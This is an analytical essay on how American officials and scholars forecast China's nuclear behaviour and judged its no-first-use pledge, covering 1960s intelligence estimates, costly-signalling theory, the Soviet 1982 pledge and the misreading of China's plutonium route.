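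4. The bomb could still deter an attack on China, and it might persuade America's Asian allies that it was wiser to accommodate Beijing.

A simple calculation shows how much weight the third step can bear. Let *g* be what China gains by using nuclear weapons first if the United States does not retaliate, *L* what it loses if the United States does, and *p* the probability of retaliation. First use pays only if

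(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *L*, which means *p* < *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If Chinese leaders thought the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, first use would make sense only if the chance of retaliation was below 1 percent. Even if they were callous enough to think it only nine times as large, the chance would have to be below 10 percent. Hardly anyone in 1963 would have thought American retaliation for a nuclear attack on American bases that unlikely. Johnson could therefore largely set aside Mao's remarks about casualties. They would undermine his forecast only if Mao was nearly indifferent to the destruction of his own state.

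The formula also explains Johnson's exception. If an invading army is about to overthrow the Chinese government anyway, retaliation adds little to what the government will lose. *L* is then close to zero, so using the bomb may look worthwhile even if retaliation is almost certain.

When China tested its bomb, the State Department's planners restated the argument from capabilities in *Implications of A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (1964). They said that their conclusions assumed "rationality and reasonable prudence" in Chinese military decisions, an assumption Stewart Alsop had rejected when he called Mao mad. The argument therefore still depends on a judgement about China's leaders, but only the fairly modest one that they wanted to survive and could see what threatened them.

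China's record by then supported that judgement. Its government seemed to calculate its risks, though it sometimes took large ones. In 1950 China had no nuclear weapons, but it went to war in Korea against the United States, which had them. It let the Quemoy crisis of 1958 subside, and in 1962 it defeated the Indian army in the Himalayas and then withdrew.

Johnson expected China to keep testing American commitment through limited military pressure. He thought it might take somewhat more risk because it overrated the psychological effect of its bomb. The planners' paper of October 1964 likewise predicted low-level border wars and support for revolutions. It did not rule out nuclear blackmail but gave several reasons for China to hold back. Nuclear threats might turn Asian opinion against Beijing, provoke Japan into serious rearmament or damage China's claim to lead the world revolutionary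 movement.

The planners thought the basic imbalance would remain even if China acquired a few missiles that could reach the United States. But they thought the Chinese and their neighbours might believe that such missiles would deter Washington where it had little at stake. In the formula, *p* would fall for an attack on a minor American partner but stay high for an attack on American bases. The calm forecast was therefore weakest for small wars in places that Americans cared little about.

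Johnson's forecast also supported a policy he favored. He wanted Washington to react quietly to the test, because a lot of official comment would make the bomb seem more important than it was. Many years later he said he had hoped to get every part of the government "singing from the same sheet of music". The Air Force's alarmed memo of February 1961 also supported a policy, a plan to distribute American nuclear weapons to allies in the region and possibly to India. These motives don't prove either forecast wrong, but they are reasons to check the arguments behind them.

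Several senior officials accepted Johnson's argument. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, reviewed the study in October 1963 and liked it. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security assistant, that if China stayed basically cautious, there was less reason to attack its nuclear plants. Johnson used the same reasoning in his April 1964 study of such an attack. But that month Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's thinking "defused the issue too much", because a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences than it suggested.

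### An estimate with something for everyone

In July 1963, between Johnson's two drafts, the intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of China's advanced weapons. They judged that neither a first test nor a limited nuclear force would lead China to adopt a general policy of military aggression, or even to take significantly greater military risks. They also judged that the Chinese would feel very much stronger and would probably think the United States more reluctant to intervene on the Asian mainland, so China would probably become more assertive. The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in a footnote that these two conclusions appeared contradictory.

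The two can be reconciled. Suppose Chinese leaders will accept at most a 5 percent risk of war with the United States. Before they have the bomb, they think shelling an island carries a 10 percent risk, so they don't do it. Afterwards they think the Americans have become more hesitant and put the risk at 4 percent, so they go ahead. They behave more aggressively even though they are no more willing to run risks than before. If they are wrong about American hesitation, the real risk is still 10 percent, and they have overplayed their hand, as Cary feared. The estimate did not explain this, so readers who expected caution and readers who expected trouble could both have found support in it.

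Paragraph 27 of the draft was even vaguer. It said that "on balance" Chinese leaders would react rationally to their nuclear achievements, but that the agencies did not rule out "radical new external courses". Richard Ewing of the State Department's intelligence bureau wanted to delete it. Burr summarises a memo in which Ewing called it a "saving" paragraph, meaning that if something unlikely happened, "we want you to remember we warned that it might". Ewing expected John McCone, the director of central intelligence, to resist the deletion, and some version of the paragraph survived.

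Ewing's complaint was sound. "We do not exclude" could mean a probability of 1 percent or 40 percent, which would justify very different policies. If the agencies had written "about one chance in twenty", officials could have weighed that risk against the risks of bombing China's plants, and later readers could have judged how good the estimate was.

Ewing also reported that the estimate gave the most optimistic plausible timetable for China, and that most of the agencies' representatives privately expected slower progress. The estimate's best guess was a test in early 1964 if all went well, or later in 1964 or 1965 if China ran into normal difficulties. China tested within that range, so the published forecast was more accurate than most representatives' private expectations.

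### What China built

China exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first nuclear test, but its arsenal grew slowly. Fravel and Medeiros show that in the mid-1980s the American and Soviet arsenals were each more than fifty times larger than China's, and that Britain and France each had about twice as many warheads as China. Chinese bombers could reach only Japan and the Russian Far East. China launched a single missile submarine in the 1980s, which made no deterrent patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s.

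The DF-5, the first Chinese missile that could reach Washington, entered service in the early 1980s. China reportedly had only four of them by the early 1990s and about twenty by the late 1990s.

| Forecast | What it expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | A more militant China, and pressure to accept it in the world community | Border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969; a seat at the United Nations in 1971 |
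| Institute for Defense Analyses, August 1962 | A higher risk that China would take a conflict to the nuclear level | No nuclear use |
| RAND, August 1962 | Caution, with China seeking gains where the risk was acceptable | No nuclear use; support for North Vietnam against the United States |
| State Department intelligence, May 1963 | No rash military action; probes at soft spots | The same support for North Vietnam, but also an attack on Soviet troops |
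| Robert Johnson, October 1963 | No first use and no gross public threats; limited military pressure | Largely correct |
| Pentagon, International Security Affairs, October 1964 | Intercontinental missiles by 1975; possibly 100 million American dead in a war by 1980 | First such missiles in the early 1980s, and very few of them |

The Pentagon office was wrong about the date, but not absurdly, since as late as 1972 American analysts thought that China might have an intercontinental missile in service by 1975 or 1976. The office's error about scale was much larger. To kill 100 million Americans with four missiles, each missile would have had to kill 25 million people, more than three times the population of New York City.

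The Joint Chiefs were right that China would gain wider acceptance, but fear of its bomb was not the main cause. Washington courted Beijing in 1971 because it wanted a counterweight to Moscow. As early as October 1963, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department expert on the Soviet Union, had suggested that modest Chinese nuclear forces might suit the United States if they could threaten the Soviet Union but not America. The chiefs were calmer by December 1964, when they reported that the test had not changed the military balance in East Asia, though they still wanted to adjust American forces.

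Johnson's prediction about threats held up well. China fought Soviet troops in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979 without threatening to use nuclear weapons. The best-known possible exception came during the tension over Taiwan in the mid-1990s, when a Chinese officer reportedly told a former American official that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. That sounds like a threat, but the officer may have meant only that China could now hit back if the United States attacked it.

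The fighting of 1969 is a harder case for the calm forecasters. The Soviet Union could have destroyed China's small nuclear force, yet by Robinson's account Chinese troops started the first clash. Johnson's argument was about nuclear first use and major aggression, and a fight over an island was neither. Still, anyone who believed more generally that nuclear inferiority would keep China from provoking a superpower would have been wrong at the first serious test. Within months Moscow was openly threatening China's nuclear plants.

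Some of the worst effects of the bomb came through China's neighbours, and an observer who looked only at China's conduct would have missed this danger. Taiwan began its own nuclear weapons programme in 1967, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Johnson had warned about India in particular, and CIA analysts had written in early 1961 that rivals of a new nuclear power might follow it.

Twenty years without China using nuclear weapons or openly threatening to use them would only slightly favour the calm forecasters over the alarmed ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the calm forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of such use or threats in that period and the alarmed forecasters gave 30 percent. The chance of neither happening would then be 95 percent on the calm view and 70 percent on the alarmed view, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1, so the alarmed forecasters could still have been reasonable.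 The size of the arsenal is better evidence, because the Pentagon office made a definite prediction about it that turned out badly wrong.

### Weakness or choice

Johnson's argument raises a more serious objection to treating China's quiet years as proof of peaceful plans. It implies that almost any government in China's position would avoid using nuclear weapons first, even one that meant to dominate Asia as soon as it could. The more convincing the argument is, the less we can infer from the quiet years about what China wanted.

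The size of China's arsenal offers a way to tell weakness from choice, since no American threat stopped China from building more warheads. It did not build more because long-range rockets were hard to make, the Great Leap Forward had ruined the economy, and the Cultural Revolution then wrecked the institutions that might have planned a larger force. Fravel and Medeiros report that the Academy of Military Sciences, the army's main research body, lost 70 percent of its authorised staff by 1969. The Second Artillery, which ran China's missiles, had no research office at its headquarters until 1978. So for years few people in China were in a position to argue for a bigger arsenal or work out its purpose.

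But these obstacles are only part of the explanation. In 1972, American analysts estimated from the capacity of China's plants that it could have as many as 120 thermonuclear and 260 fission weapons. According to the later estimates, it had about 75 warheads in 1974. The analysts may have overestimated the plants' capacity, but China did have fissile material to spare.

China's leaders said repeatedly that a few weapons were enough. Mao said in 1960 that China might make a few atomic bombs as a defensive weapon and had no intention of using them. He later reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six, nobody could bomb his cities. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing nuclear weapons when it had the power to counterattack. They could have said most of this to foreigners whatever they intended. Deng was perhaps more candid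 in 1975 with the officials who built China's missiles: "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." That remark supports both the explanation that China could not afford many missiles and the explanation that Deng thought a few would do.

China's priorities for improving its nuclear force are better evidence of its intentions than the number of warheads it had. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, said the missiles first had to survive a surprise attack and take less time to prepare for launch, and only then would China worry about accuracy. Accuracy matters most to a country that plans to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch, because silos are small, hard targets, while a country that plans to retaliate against cities can manage without much accuracy but needs weapons that survive. Zhang's order of priorities fits retaliation, and poverty explains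 it less easily than it explains a small arsenal, because a poor country could still have put accuracy first.

Fravel and Medeiros find that leaders' beliefs continued to shape China's nuclear force even when money and technical expertise became available after the early 1980s. The best estimates put the arsenal at up to 151 warheads in 1985 and around 120 in 2008, while the Chinese economy grew roughly tenfold. If poverty had been the main constraint, the arsenal should have grown as well.

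Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, go further, saying that senior Chinese leaders have never seen nuclear weapons as a means of fighting or winning wars. If that is right, a China with many more missiles would still not have threatened its neighbours with them. But the claim is based largely on what Chinese leaders and strategists have said and written, in a system where few people could question Mao's and Deng's views. It may therefore describe the official line better than what a future leader would do in a crisis.

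Ford offers a third explanation, besides weakness and belief, for China's restraint in the 1980s and after. He connects the restraint with Deng's maxim "bide your time and hide your capabilities". Deng needed Western technology and export markets, and he might have lost both if China had begun a large nuclear build-up. Ford thinks China kept its ambitions in these years and was building up its overall power for a time when it would no longer have to hide it. Yarhi-Milo would call such a state opportunistic.

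This explanation is hard to distinguish from sincere belief, because both predict a small arsenal in a country that could afford a large one. The arsenal's flat size between 1985 and 2008 is strong evidence against the idea that China was simply too poor, but it does little to show whether China thought a few weapons were enough or was waiting to build more. Even Ford describes China's nuclear policy in that period as cautious and, on the whole, fundamentally defensive. He and the scholars who stress belief disagree mainly about what China would do next.

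The build-up since 2020 favours Ford on that point. In 2022 the Pentagon expected it to produce about 1,500 warheads by 2035, whereas Cunningham and Fravel had forecast a much more modest expansion. But the build-up does not settle what Mao or Deng intended. Deng said in 1981 that China would have more nuclear weapons if its rivals had more, and Cunningham and Fravel expected China to enlarge its arsenal in response to American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012, may also want a different arsenal from the one his predecessors wanted.

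## Declared doctrine: when a promise is evidence

Beijing announced its first nuclear test the day it took place, in a statement that was mostly an attack on the United States. The Chinese Government complained of American nuclear submarines in Japan and submarine-launched Polaris missiles in the Taiwan Strait. It called the test ban treaty "a big fraud" and repeated that the atom bomb was a paper tiger. It said it was arming to defend itself and to break the monopoly of the nuclear powers, which it accused of growing haughty because nobody could respond in kind.

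In a single sentence, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances". The government also proposed a summit of all countries to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons. As a first step, it wanted countries that had nuclear weapons, or soon would, to agree not to use them against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or one another.

### What a reader could learn in October 1964

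The stated motive was weak evidence, since nuclear powers routinely describe their weapons as defensive. The call for a ban was hardly better. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* describes a fuller version from July 1963, in which Beijing asked all countries to destroy their nuclear weapons, dismantle their foreign military bases and stop all nuclear tests, including underground ones. This would have required the United States to give up a huge arsenal and bases around the world, and China to give up a bomb it did not yet have. Beijing could safely assume that the Americans would refuse, and it went on preparing its own test.

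Even a China that hoped to use nuclear weapons one day would have lost little by pledging not to use them first. If Robert Johnson was right about American retaliation, first use would have been too dangerous for China anyway. The pledge also weakened the argument for bombing China's nuclear plants and left Washington to explain why it would not make the same promise.

Still, by publicly pledging not to use nuclear weapons first, China gave up a threat that a cornered state might want. The side with weaker conventional forces often keeps that option open. NATO, the American-led alliance in Europe, did so because it feared losing a conventional war to the Soviet army, and Pakistan does so against India. China also faced an enemy with far better conventional forces, and it could have hinted that it would answer an invasion with an atomic bomb. Johnson thought it might actually do so. The pledge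 is therefore weak evidence that China's leaders saw the bomb mainly as a response to other countries' nuclear weapons.

The wording mattered more later. "Under any circumstances" allowed no exceptions, so if a Chinese general suggested one, it would stand out. As China slowly acquired the means to break the promise, foreigners could also look for signs that it was preparing to do so.

### When a liar would not copy the signal

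Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a promise is stronger evidence if a government that didn't mean it would lose a lot by making it, even if an honest government would lose nothing.

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to arrange this. It can *sink costs*, by spending something now that it will not get back whatever happens, or *tie its hands*, by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argues that these are only two of four possibilities, because the loss can come now or later and may or may not depend on what the government goes on to do.

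| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Nuclear example | Who would not copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, with no refund | Building a nuclear base in an allied country | A government to which the ally is worth less than the base |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to answer a nuclear attack on an ally | A government that expects to back down and would suffer badly for it |
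| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Guarding and staffing the base for decades | A government that will soon lose interest in the ally but could not stop paying |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Building fallout shelters | A government that will never fight, and so will never need them |

Real signals usually combine several of these. Quek reports that the United States spent a total of $384 million building specialised facilities for nuclear weapons at allied airbases, and roughly estimates that maintaining one nuclear base in Europe costs $260 million a year, so upkeep soon exceeds the cost of construction. But upkeep commits a government only if leaving is difficult. If the government can fly the weapons home, an ally may doubt that it will keep paying.

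Reducible costs can make fairly inexpensive acts convincing. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, and Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both measures would have made a war less terrible for the United States without making an American victory more likely. A president who was bluffing would have had no use for hospitals prepared for casualties. The hospital report was among the last pieces of intelligence Khrushchev received before he proposed a settlement.

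Quek also tested how people judge such signals, using 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the signal carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. They rated how likely X was to carry out its threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible under all four mechanisms, but a cost of 2 did so only if X would recover it by carrying out the threat. Participants knew the exact cost to X, which governments rarely do, and judged threats rather than promises of peace. If officials react in a similar way, though, a signal with a small cost will often be no more credible than one with no cost.

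The same reasoning applies to restraint. Suppose that a new nuclear state can choose to build only a few slow, inaccurate missiles and store the warheads separately. If its rivals conclude that it is peaceful, they leave it alone, which is worth 10 to it in some common unit. A state that wants the bomb only for retaliation loses 3 by this restraint, because a slow force is easier to destroy. A state that plans to strike first, or to threaten to, loses 14, because it gives up what it wanted the bomb for.

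The retaliator gains 10 − 3 = 7 from restraint, so it holds back. The would-be first striker would end up with 10 − 14 = −4, so it builds the faster force. A rival that sees restraint can now tell which kind of state it faces. In general, the signal separates the two when

cost to the sincere state < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere state

Now suppose that both states are poor and have only just tested a bomb. Neither could build a force capable of a first strike for years, so the would-be first striker gives up perhaps 2 by holding back, for a net gain of 10 − 2 = 8. The retaliator also gains by holding back, so restraint doesn't show the rival which kind of state it faces. China was close to this position in 1964.

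The signal can also fail if a retaliator would lose too much by being honest. If the rival builds missile defences and very accurate weapons, the retaliator's small, slow force might no longer survive an attack, and it might lose 12 by showing restraint. It would then build up too, so the rival would see a build-up whatever the other state's intentions and could not infer much from it.

### Why it is harder to look harmless than to look tough

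Governments use threats to convince others that they will fight, and reassurance to convince them that they won't, or at least that their aims are compatible. In its 1964 statement, China did both, promising not to strike first and praising the bomb as an encouragement to "revolutionary peoples". The two don't necessarily conflict, because a threat works only if the target also believes that it will be safe if it complies.

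Yoder argues that reassurance is generally the harder of the two, and that it becomes harder still when a state's power is rising. A weak state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well whatever its intentions, because bad behaviour might provoke its rivals into stopping its growth. In the example above, being left alone was worth 10. For a state that plans to use its strength later, the years of undisturbed growth might be worth another 6. Its benefit would then be 16, more than the 14 it loses by restraint, so it would now copy the peaceful state.

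Americans had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s because, as Yoder notes, even a hostile China would have had reason to cooperate for the sake of its economic growth. But rivals can take a rising state's threats seriously, because a state that is willing to fight today will probably be more willing when it is stronger.

Leaders also find it harder to tie their hands with a reassurance than with a threat. Voters may punish a leader who threatens war and then backs down, but they are less likely to punish one who promises restraint and then acts tough. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for breaking a threat, or not at all. If a Chinese leader used a nuclear weapon first to avoid losing a war over Taiwan, public anger over the broken 1964 promise would probably not be the greatest danger that leader faced. Stronger reassurances,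 such as reducing one's forces, leave even a peaceful state more exposed to its enemies, so sincere governments may refuse to send the signals that would distinguish them from insincere ones.

Finally, outsiders often cannot tell which aim lies behind a state's action. China's claims in the South China Sea might be about natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national pride. Washington would worry much more about military power and control of shipping than about the other motives, so Beijing has reason to stress national pride even if it wants to control the shipping lanes. Outsiders can also be wrongly suspicious. In the late nineteenth century the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere, but once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries turned out to agree on most of what Britain cared about.

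### How China stored and planned to use its weapons

For about fifty years, China's nuclear posture largely matched its promise. Cunningham and Fravel report that China kept its warheads and missiles in separate places. Crews therefore had to collect a warhead and attach it before launch, and older missiles also needed slow fuelling. Such a force cannot fire within minutes of an order, but it suits a country that expects to absorb an attack and retaliate later.

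Storing warheads apart from missiles is weaker evidence against a planned attack than against a hurried one, because a government that intended to strike first could attach the warheads beforehand and hope that nobody noticed them being moved. The small size of China's force was a better safeguard, since China had too few missiles able to reach the United States to prevent a devastating reply to a surprise attack. But even this force would have been enough against a neighbour without nuclear weapons, so there the outside world had to rely more on China's promise and its fear of the United States.

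Military textbooks are another kind of evidence. Cunningham and Fravel looked at Chinese ones published between 1987 and 2013, including one with restricted circulation written for the Second Artillery. All of them described only one campaign for nuclear weapons, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack on China. Planning followed two principles. "Close defence" meant making sure the missiles survived, at first by hiding them and later also by moving them around. "Key-point counterstrikes" meant retaliating against cities, industry and easily damaged military targets such as bases, possibly in several waves.

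Such books are better evidence than speeches to foreigners, because officers use them to learn what they will have to do. Chinese military newspapers have described similar training, in which missile crews shelter in tunnels during a simulated nuclear attack and launch afterwards, though publicity about exercises may be selective. Cunningham and Fravel talked to many Chinese military and civilian experts in 2014 but could not interview the Second Artillery's own planners or operators.

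The textbooks also contain one of the best reasons to doubt the promise. The restricted manual, from 2004, suggested that China could publicly lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons to deter conventional attacks on its nuclear sites and other major targets. At about the same time, Chinese strategists debated whether to abandon the promise, partly because American conventional weapons might one day destroy Chinese missiles or the Three Gorges Dam. China retained it, but a 2013 military textbook remarked that letting people express different views can sometimes deter an enemy better than presenting a single position.

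Cunningham and Fravel heard in Beijing that the government had decided how it would respond if American conventional weapons hit its nuclear forces, but would not make the decision public. Some experts thought it might retaliate with nuclear weapons if the damage resembled that of a nuclear attack. Cunningham and Fravel call this "limited ambiguity" and warn that it could backfire. If Americans come to believe that China would drop its promise in a crisis, they have more reason to plan an early attack on its missiles, the kind of attack the ambiguity is supposed to prevent.

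### The Soviet promise of 1982

In June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at the United Nations. In *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982), Brezhnev declared that the Soviet Union "assumes an obligation" not to use nuclear weapons first, with immediate effect. Moscow had said this before, but according to the Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley*, it had never publicly vowed it in an international forum.

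Brezhnev's promise was very close to China's. Like Beijing, he urged the other nuclear powers to make the same commitment and said he favoured eliminating nuclear weapons. But he added that Soviet policy would continue to take account of what the other nuclear powers did, whereas China had promised without conditions.

The circumstances differed more. The Soviet general staff thought it had the advantage in conventional forces in Europe, so it was most likely to win a war fought without nuclear weapons. NATO relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first and was about to install new missiles in Western Europe, which a large peace movement fiercely opposed. The Soviet government would therefore have made its promise in 1982 whether it meant it or only wanted to embarrass NATO.

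Much of what we know about the plans behind the promise comes from East Germany, a member of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. After German unification, researchers could read some 25,000 files of the East German army. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) describes plans in these files for an offensive through West Germany to the Atlantic. Between 78 and 90 nuclear weapons were available to support the East German troops, with yields of up to 100 kilotons, more than six times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Planners had already chosen targets for the first strikes and later ones.

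Exercises continued after 1982. At the end of one in 1983, Marshal Kulikov, the Pact's commander, said war would force the Pact "to use our entire arsenal". Nuclear operations seem to have dropped out of the exercises in the mid-1980s, perhaps partly because of the promise, but they returned in 1988. A staff exercise in 1989 simulated 76 nuclear strikes on Schleswig-Holstein, a single region of West Germany.

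None of this proves that Moscow meant to strike first. Boll notes that nobody has found a record of how Soviet leaders would have decided to release nuclear weapons. In a March 1975 exercise script (Wilson Center, 1975), "Westerners" attack the Pact, lose ground and then resort to nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) presents other files as evidence that the Pact planned to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly because NATO was about to. But the main documents it cites on this point were written in 1977 and 1978, before Brezhnev's promise.

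Former Soviet officers gave a different account to researchers working for the Pentagon. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises the resulting study, which concluded that the Soviet Union had followed a no-first-use policy since the mid-1970s. On this account, Western readers of the East German files mistook *pre-emption*, an attack on an enemy already preparing to fire, for an unprovoked first strike. Brezhnev reportedly renounced even pre-emption in 1980. The officers had an obvious interest in looking peaceful, but their account fits a 1981 general staff study that concluded any use of nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

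A general who fires because he thinks the enemy is about to fire may call it pre-emption rather than a first strike, but he has still used nuclear weapons first and broken the promise. He may also be mistaken about the enemy. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet forces in East Germany responded by putting fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert. If the officers are right, Brezhnev's promise was probably sincere, but Soviet forces could have broken it by accident within hours.

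Able Archer also shows the danger of reading too much into exercises. Heuser (2016), in *Military Exercises and the Dangers of Misunderstandings*, describes Western planners who were sure that Moscow understood their exercises to be defensive. They knew that Eastern spies were reading NATO's secrets and thought this would reassure the Soviets. Yet NATO's large exercises always ended in simulated nuclear use, and some Soviet commanders feared that one of them might be cover for an attack. Western analysts studying the Pact's exercises should likewise remember that armies rehearse many things their governments hope never to do.

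Even so, China's promise deserved more weight than Brezhnev's. China would have had to change how it stored its weapons to fire first quickly, and build a different force to disarm a superpower. The Soviet Union would have had to change almost nothing to do either. Russia dropped the promise from its military doctrine in 1993, when its conventional forces had collapsed and Moscow no longer expected to do well in a war without nuclear weapons.

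### The case against China's promise today

China's posture has changed since Cunningham and Fravel wrote in 2015, and the sceptics now have a stronger case. *A Dragon in Sheep's Clothing* (Hesser 2023), a paper by a US Air Force major, lists several developments that are hard to reconcile with a purely retaliatory force. China has dug hundreds of silos for intercontinental missiles, developed nuclear-capable hypersonic weapons and mixed its nuclear forces with its conventional ones. It has also tested a weapon that travels part of the way round the earth in orbit before coming down. Hesser adds that Beijing dismisses requests to explain these developments.

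Hesser thinks China's posture has become more threatening than its policy calls for because China fears falling behind technologically and tends to do what other great powers do. He does not conclude that the promise is a lie. If he is right, foreigners cannot infer an aggressive plan from the new weapons. This should not reassure them much, because a later leader could use the weapons to threaten others even if China did not acquire them for that purpose.

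Defenders of the promise can reply that a retaliatory force has to grow if the enemy's defences do. One Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue, cited by Cunningham and Fravel, thought China would need 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors, however many that was. Even a state that sincerely intended only to retaliate could not safely keep its force small in that situation. By this logic almost any number of warheads, including a thousand, might be purely defensive, so the argument is a poor guide to where China will stop.

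The silos raise a more specific worry because missiles in them are easy to find and may not survive an accurate attack. Their owner is therefore tempted to *launch on warning*, which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. This keeps the promise if the warning is genuine, but if it is false, China would start a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating. Cunningham and Fravel themselves classed launch on warning as a first-use posture and mentioned that Chinese strategists were debating it. Launch on warning also requires keeping warheads on missiles in peacetime, which removes one of the best pieces of evidence for the old policy.

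In a white paper on arms control in November 2025, China's government repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, in the same unconditional terms as in 1964, and said that it kept its nuclear forces at the minimum its security required. A month later, in its annual report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 600s of warheads as of 2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also judged that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. In earlier editions, it said that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional defeat gravely threatened the state's survival.

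Both governments could be telling the truth about the weapons, since a country can own 1,000 warheads and never fire first. They disagree about what China would do if it were losing a war. No one can tell from the white paper or the warhead count, and Beijing itself may not know. The United States is asking China to prove its no-first-use promise, though Washington has never made one and considers doing so too dangerous.

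### Checking a promise before anyone breaks it

Other governments can't safely wait to see whether a no-first-use promise holds, because the proof that it has failed would be a nuclear explosion. They can start by asking whether the country's forces would look any different without the promise. China's small, slow force with its warheads in storage would have been an odd choice for a country that planned to fire first. Soviet aircraft in East Germany could have carried the same bombs to the same targets whether or not Brezhnev had sent his message to New York. By this standard, China's promise is weaker evidence in 2026 than it was in 2015, because loaded missiles in silos are useful both for launching on warning and for striking first.

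Budgets and training show whether a country's military is preparing to keep a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China spent heavily on hiding its missiles and making them mobile, as a country would if it expected to be hit first, and it taught its officers only one kind of nuclear campaign, retaliation. If a future Chinese textbook described a second kind, such as early strikes to stop a conventional defeat, that would be more worrying than another hundred warheads. The Soviet Union's allies were still rehearsing nuclear attacks on West Germany seven years after Moscow promised not to use nuclear weapons first.

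A promise is also better evidence when outsiders would notice preparations to break it. Moving warheads from a depot to distant launchers takes time and vehicles, and satellites may detect it. There is much less to see once warheads sit permanently on missiles in closed silos. Outsiders can do little with a promise they cannot check, as a dispute in early 2026 showed. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020, despite its declared moratorium on testing. Beijing denied it, and other governments could not easily tell who was right because a small enough underground explosion leaves very little trace.

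China could make its promise more convincing by letting foreign inspectors confirm that its warheads were still in storage. But the inspectors would also learn where the warheads were, which China has spent sixty years trying to hide from the Americans.

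## Mirror-imaging and other errors of the observer

Analysts interpreting the silos, the textbooks and the promises often make a mistake called *mirror-imaging*, which is assuming that another actor reasons, values or builds things as the observer would in its place. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who wrote a standard book on such mistakes, described it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. For example, an analyst who does not know what Beijing will do predicts that it will do what Washington would. Some writers on AI say Americans are mirror-imaging when they assume that China must be racing to build human-level AI because American companies are.

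The assumption is sometimes right. Any country that wants a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium. Most governments want to survive, and Robert Johnson's forecast that China would be cautious depended mostly on that. Mirror-imaging is a mistake when the observer has no other reason to expect the similarity, or ignores evidence against it.

When Stewart Alsop called Mao mad, he made nearly the opposite mistake by assuming that the other side was uniquely irrational. Treating every act as confirmation of what one already believes is a different kind of error, because it is a way of handling evidence and can protect any belief. An official may be sure that the Soviets think like Americans, or sure that they don't, and dismiss contrary facts either way.

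A little probability theory shows what is wrong with that habit. Let *H* be the hypothesis that an adversary is hostile, and *E* a concession that it may or may not make. Then

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(no *E*) × P(*H* given no *E*)

The official's opinion today should be an average of the two opinions he might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose he puts the chance of hostility at 70 percent and thinks a concession and a refusal equally likely. If a refusal would raise his estimate to 80 percent, a concession has to lower it to 60. An official who would take a refusal as proof of hostility and a concession as a hostile trick breaks this rule, whatever the adversary wants.

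### The search for Chinese plutonium

American analysts began presuming in December 1960 that China would use plutonium in its first nuclear test. This was a reasonable guess from precedent and engineering, and they had little else to go on. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all used plutonium in their first tests. Burr and Richelson add that a simple bomb needs considerably less plutonium than uranium, and that enriching uranium to weapons grade is laborious.

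The analysts kept the presumption as the evidence changed. In April 1962 they still thought a plutonium device highly likely, although they had no evidence that China was building a plant to make plutonium. In March 1963 a U-2 photographed a nuclear complex at Baotou in northern China. The analysts decided that it was a plutonium reactor, apparently because it looked like a French one. The Baotou plant actually made uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in producing enriched uranium.

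A Soviet source may have encouraged the mistake. According to Burr, the apparent Soviet official behind the CIA item of March 1963 predicted that China would have a "plutonium weapon" in a few years and said that Soviet aid had not included information on how to build a gaseous diffusion plant. Such a plant enriches uranium by pumping it as a gas through thousands of fine barriers.

China had a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Officials of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought the building could hold about 1,800 compressor stages, but producing weapons-grade uranium required 4,000. Taiwan's intelligence services believed Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken them seriously. The plant produced its first satisfactory weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

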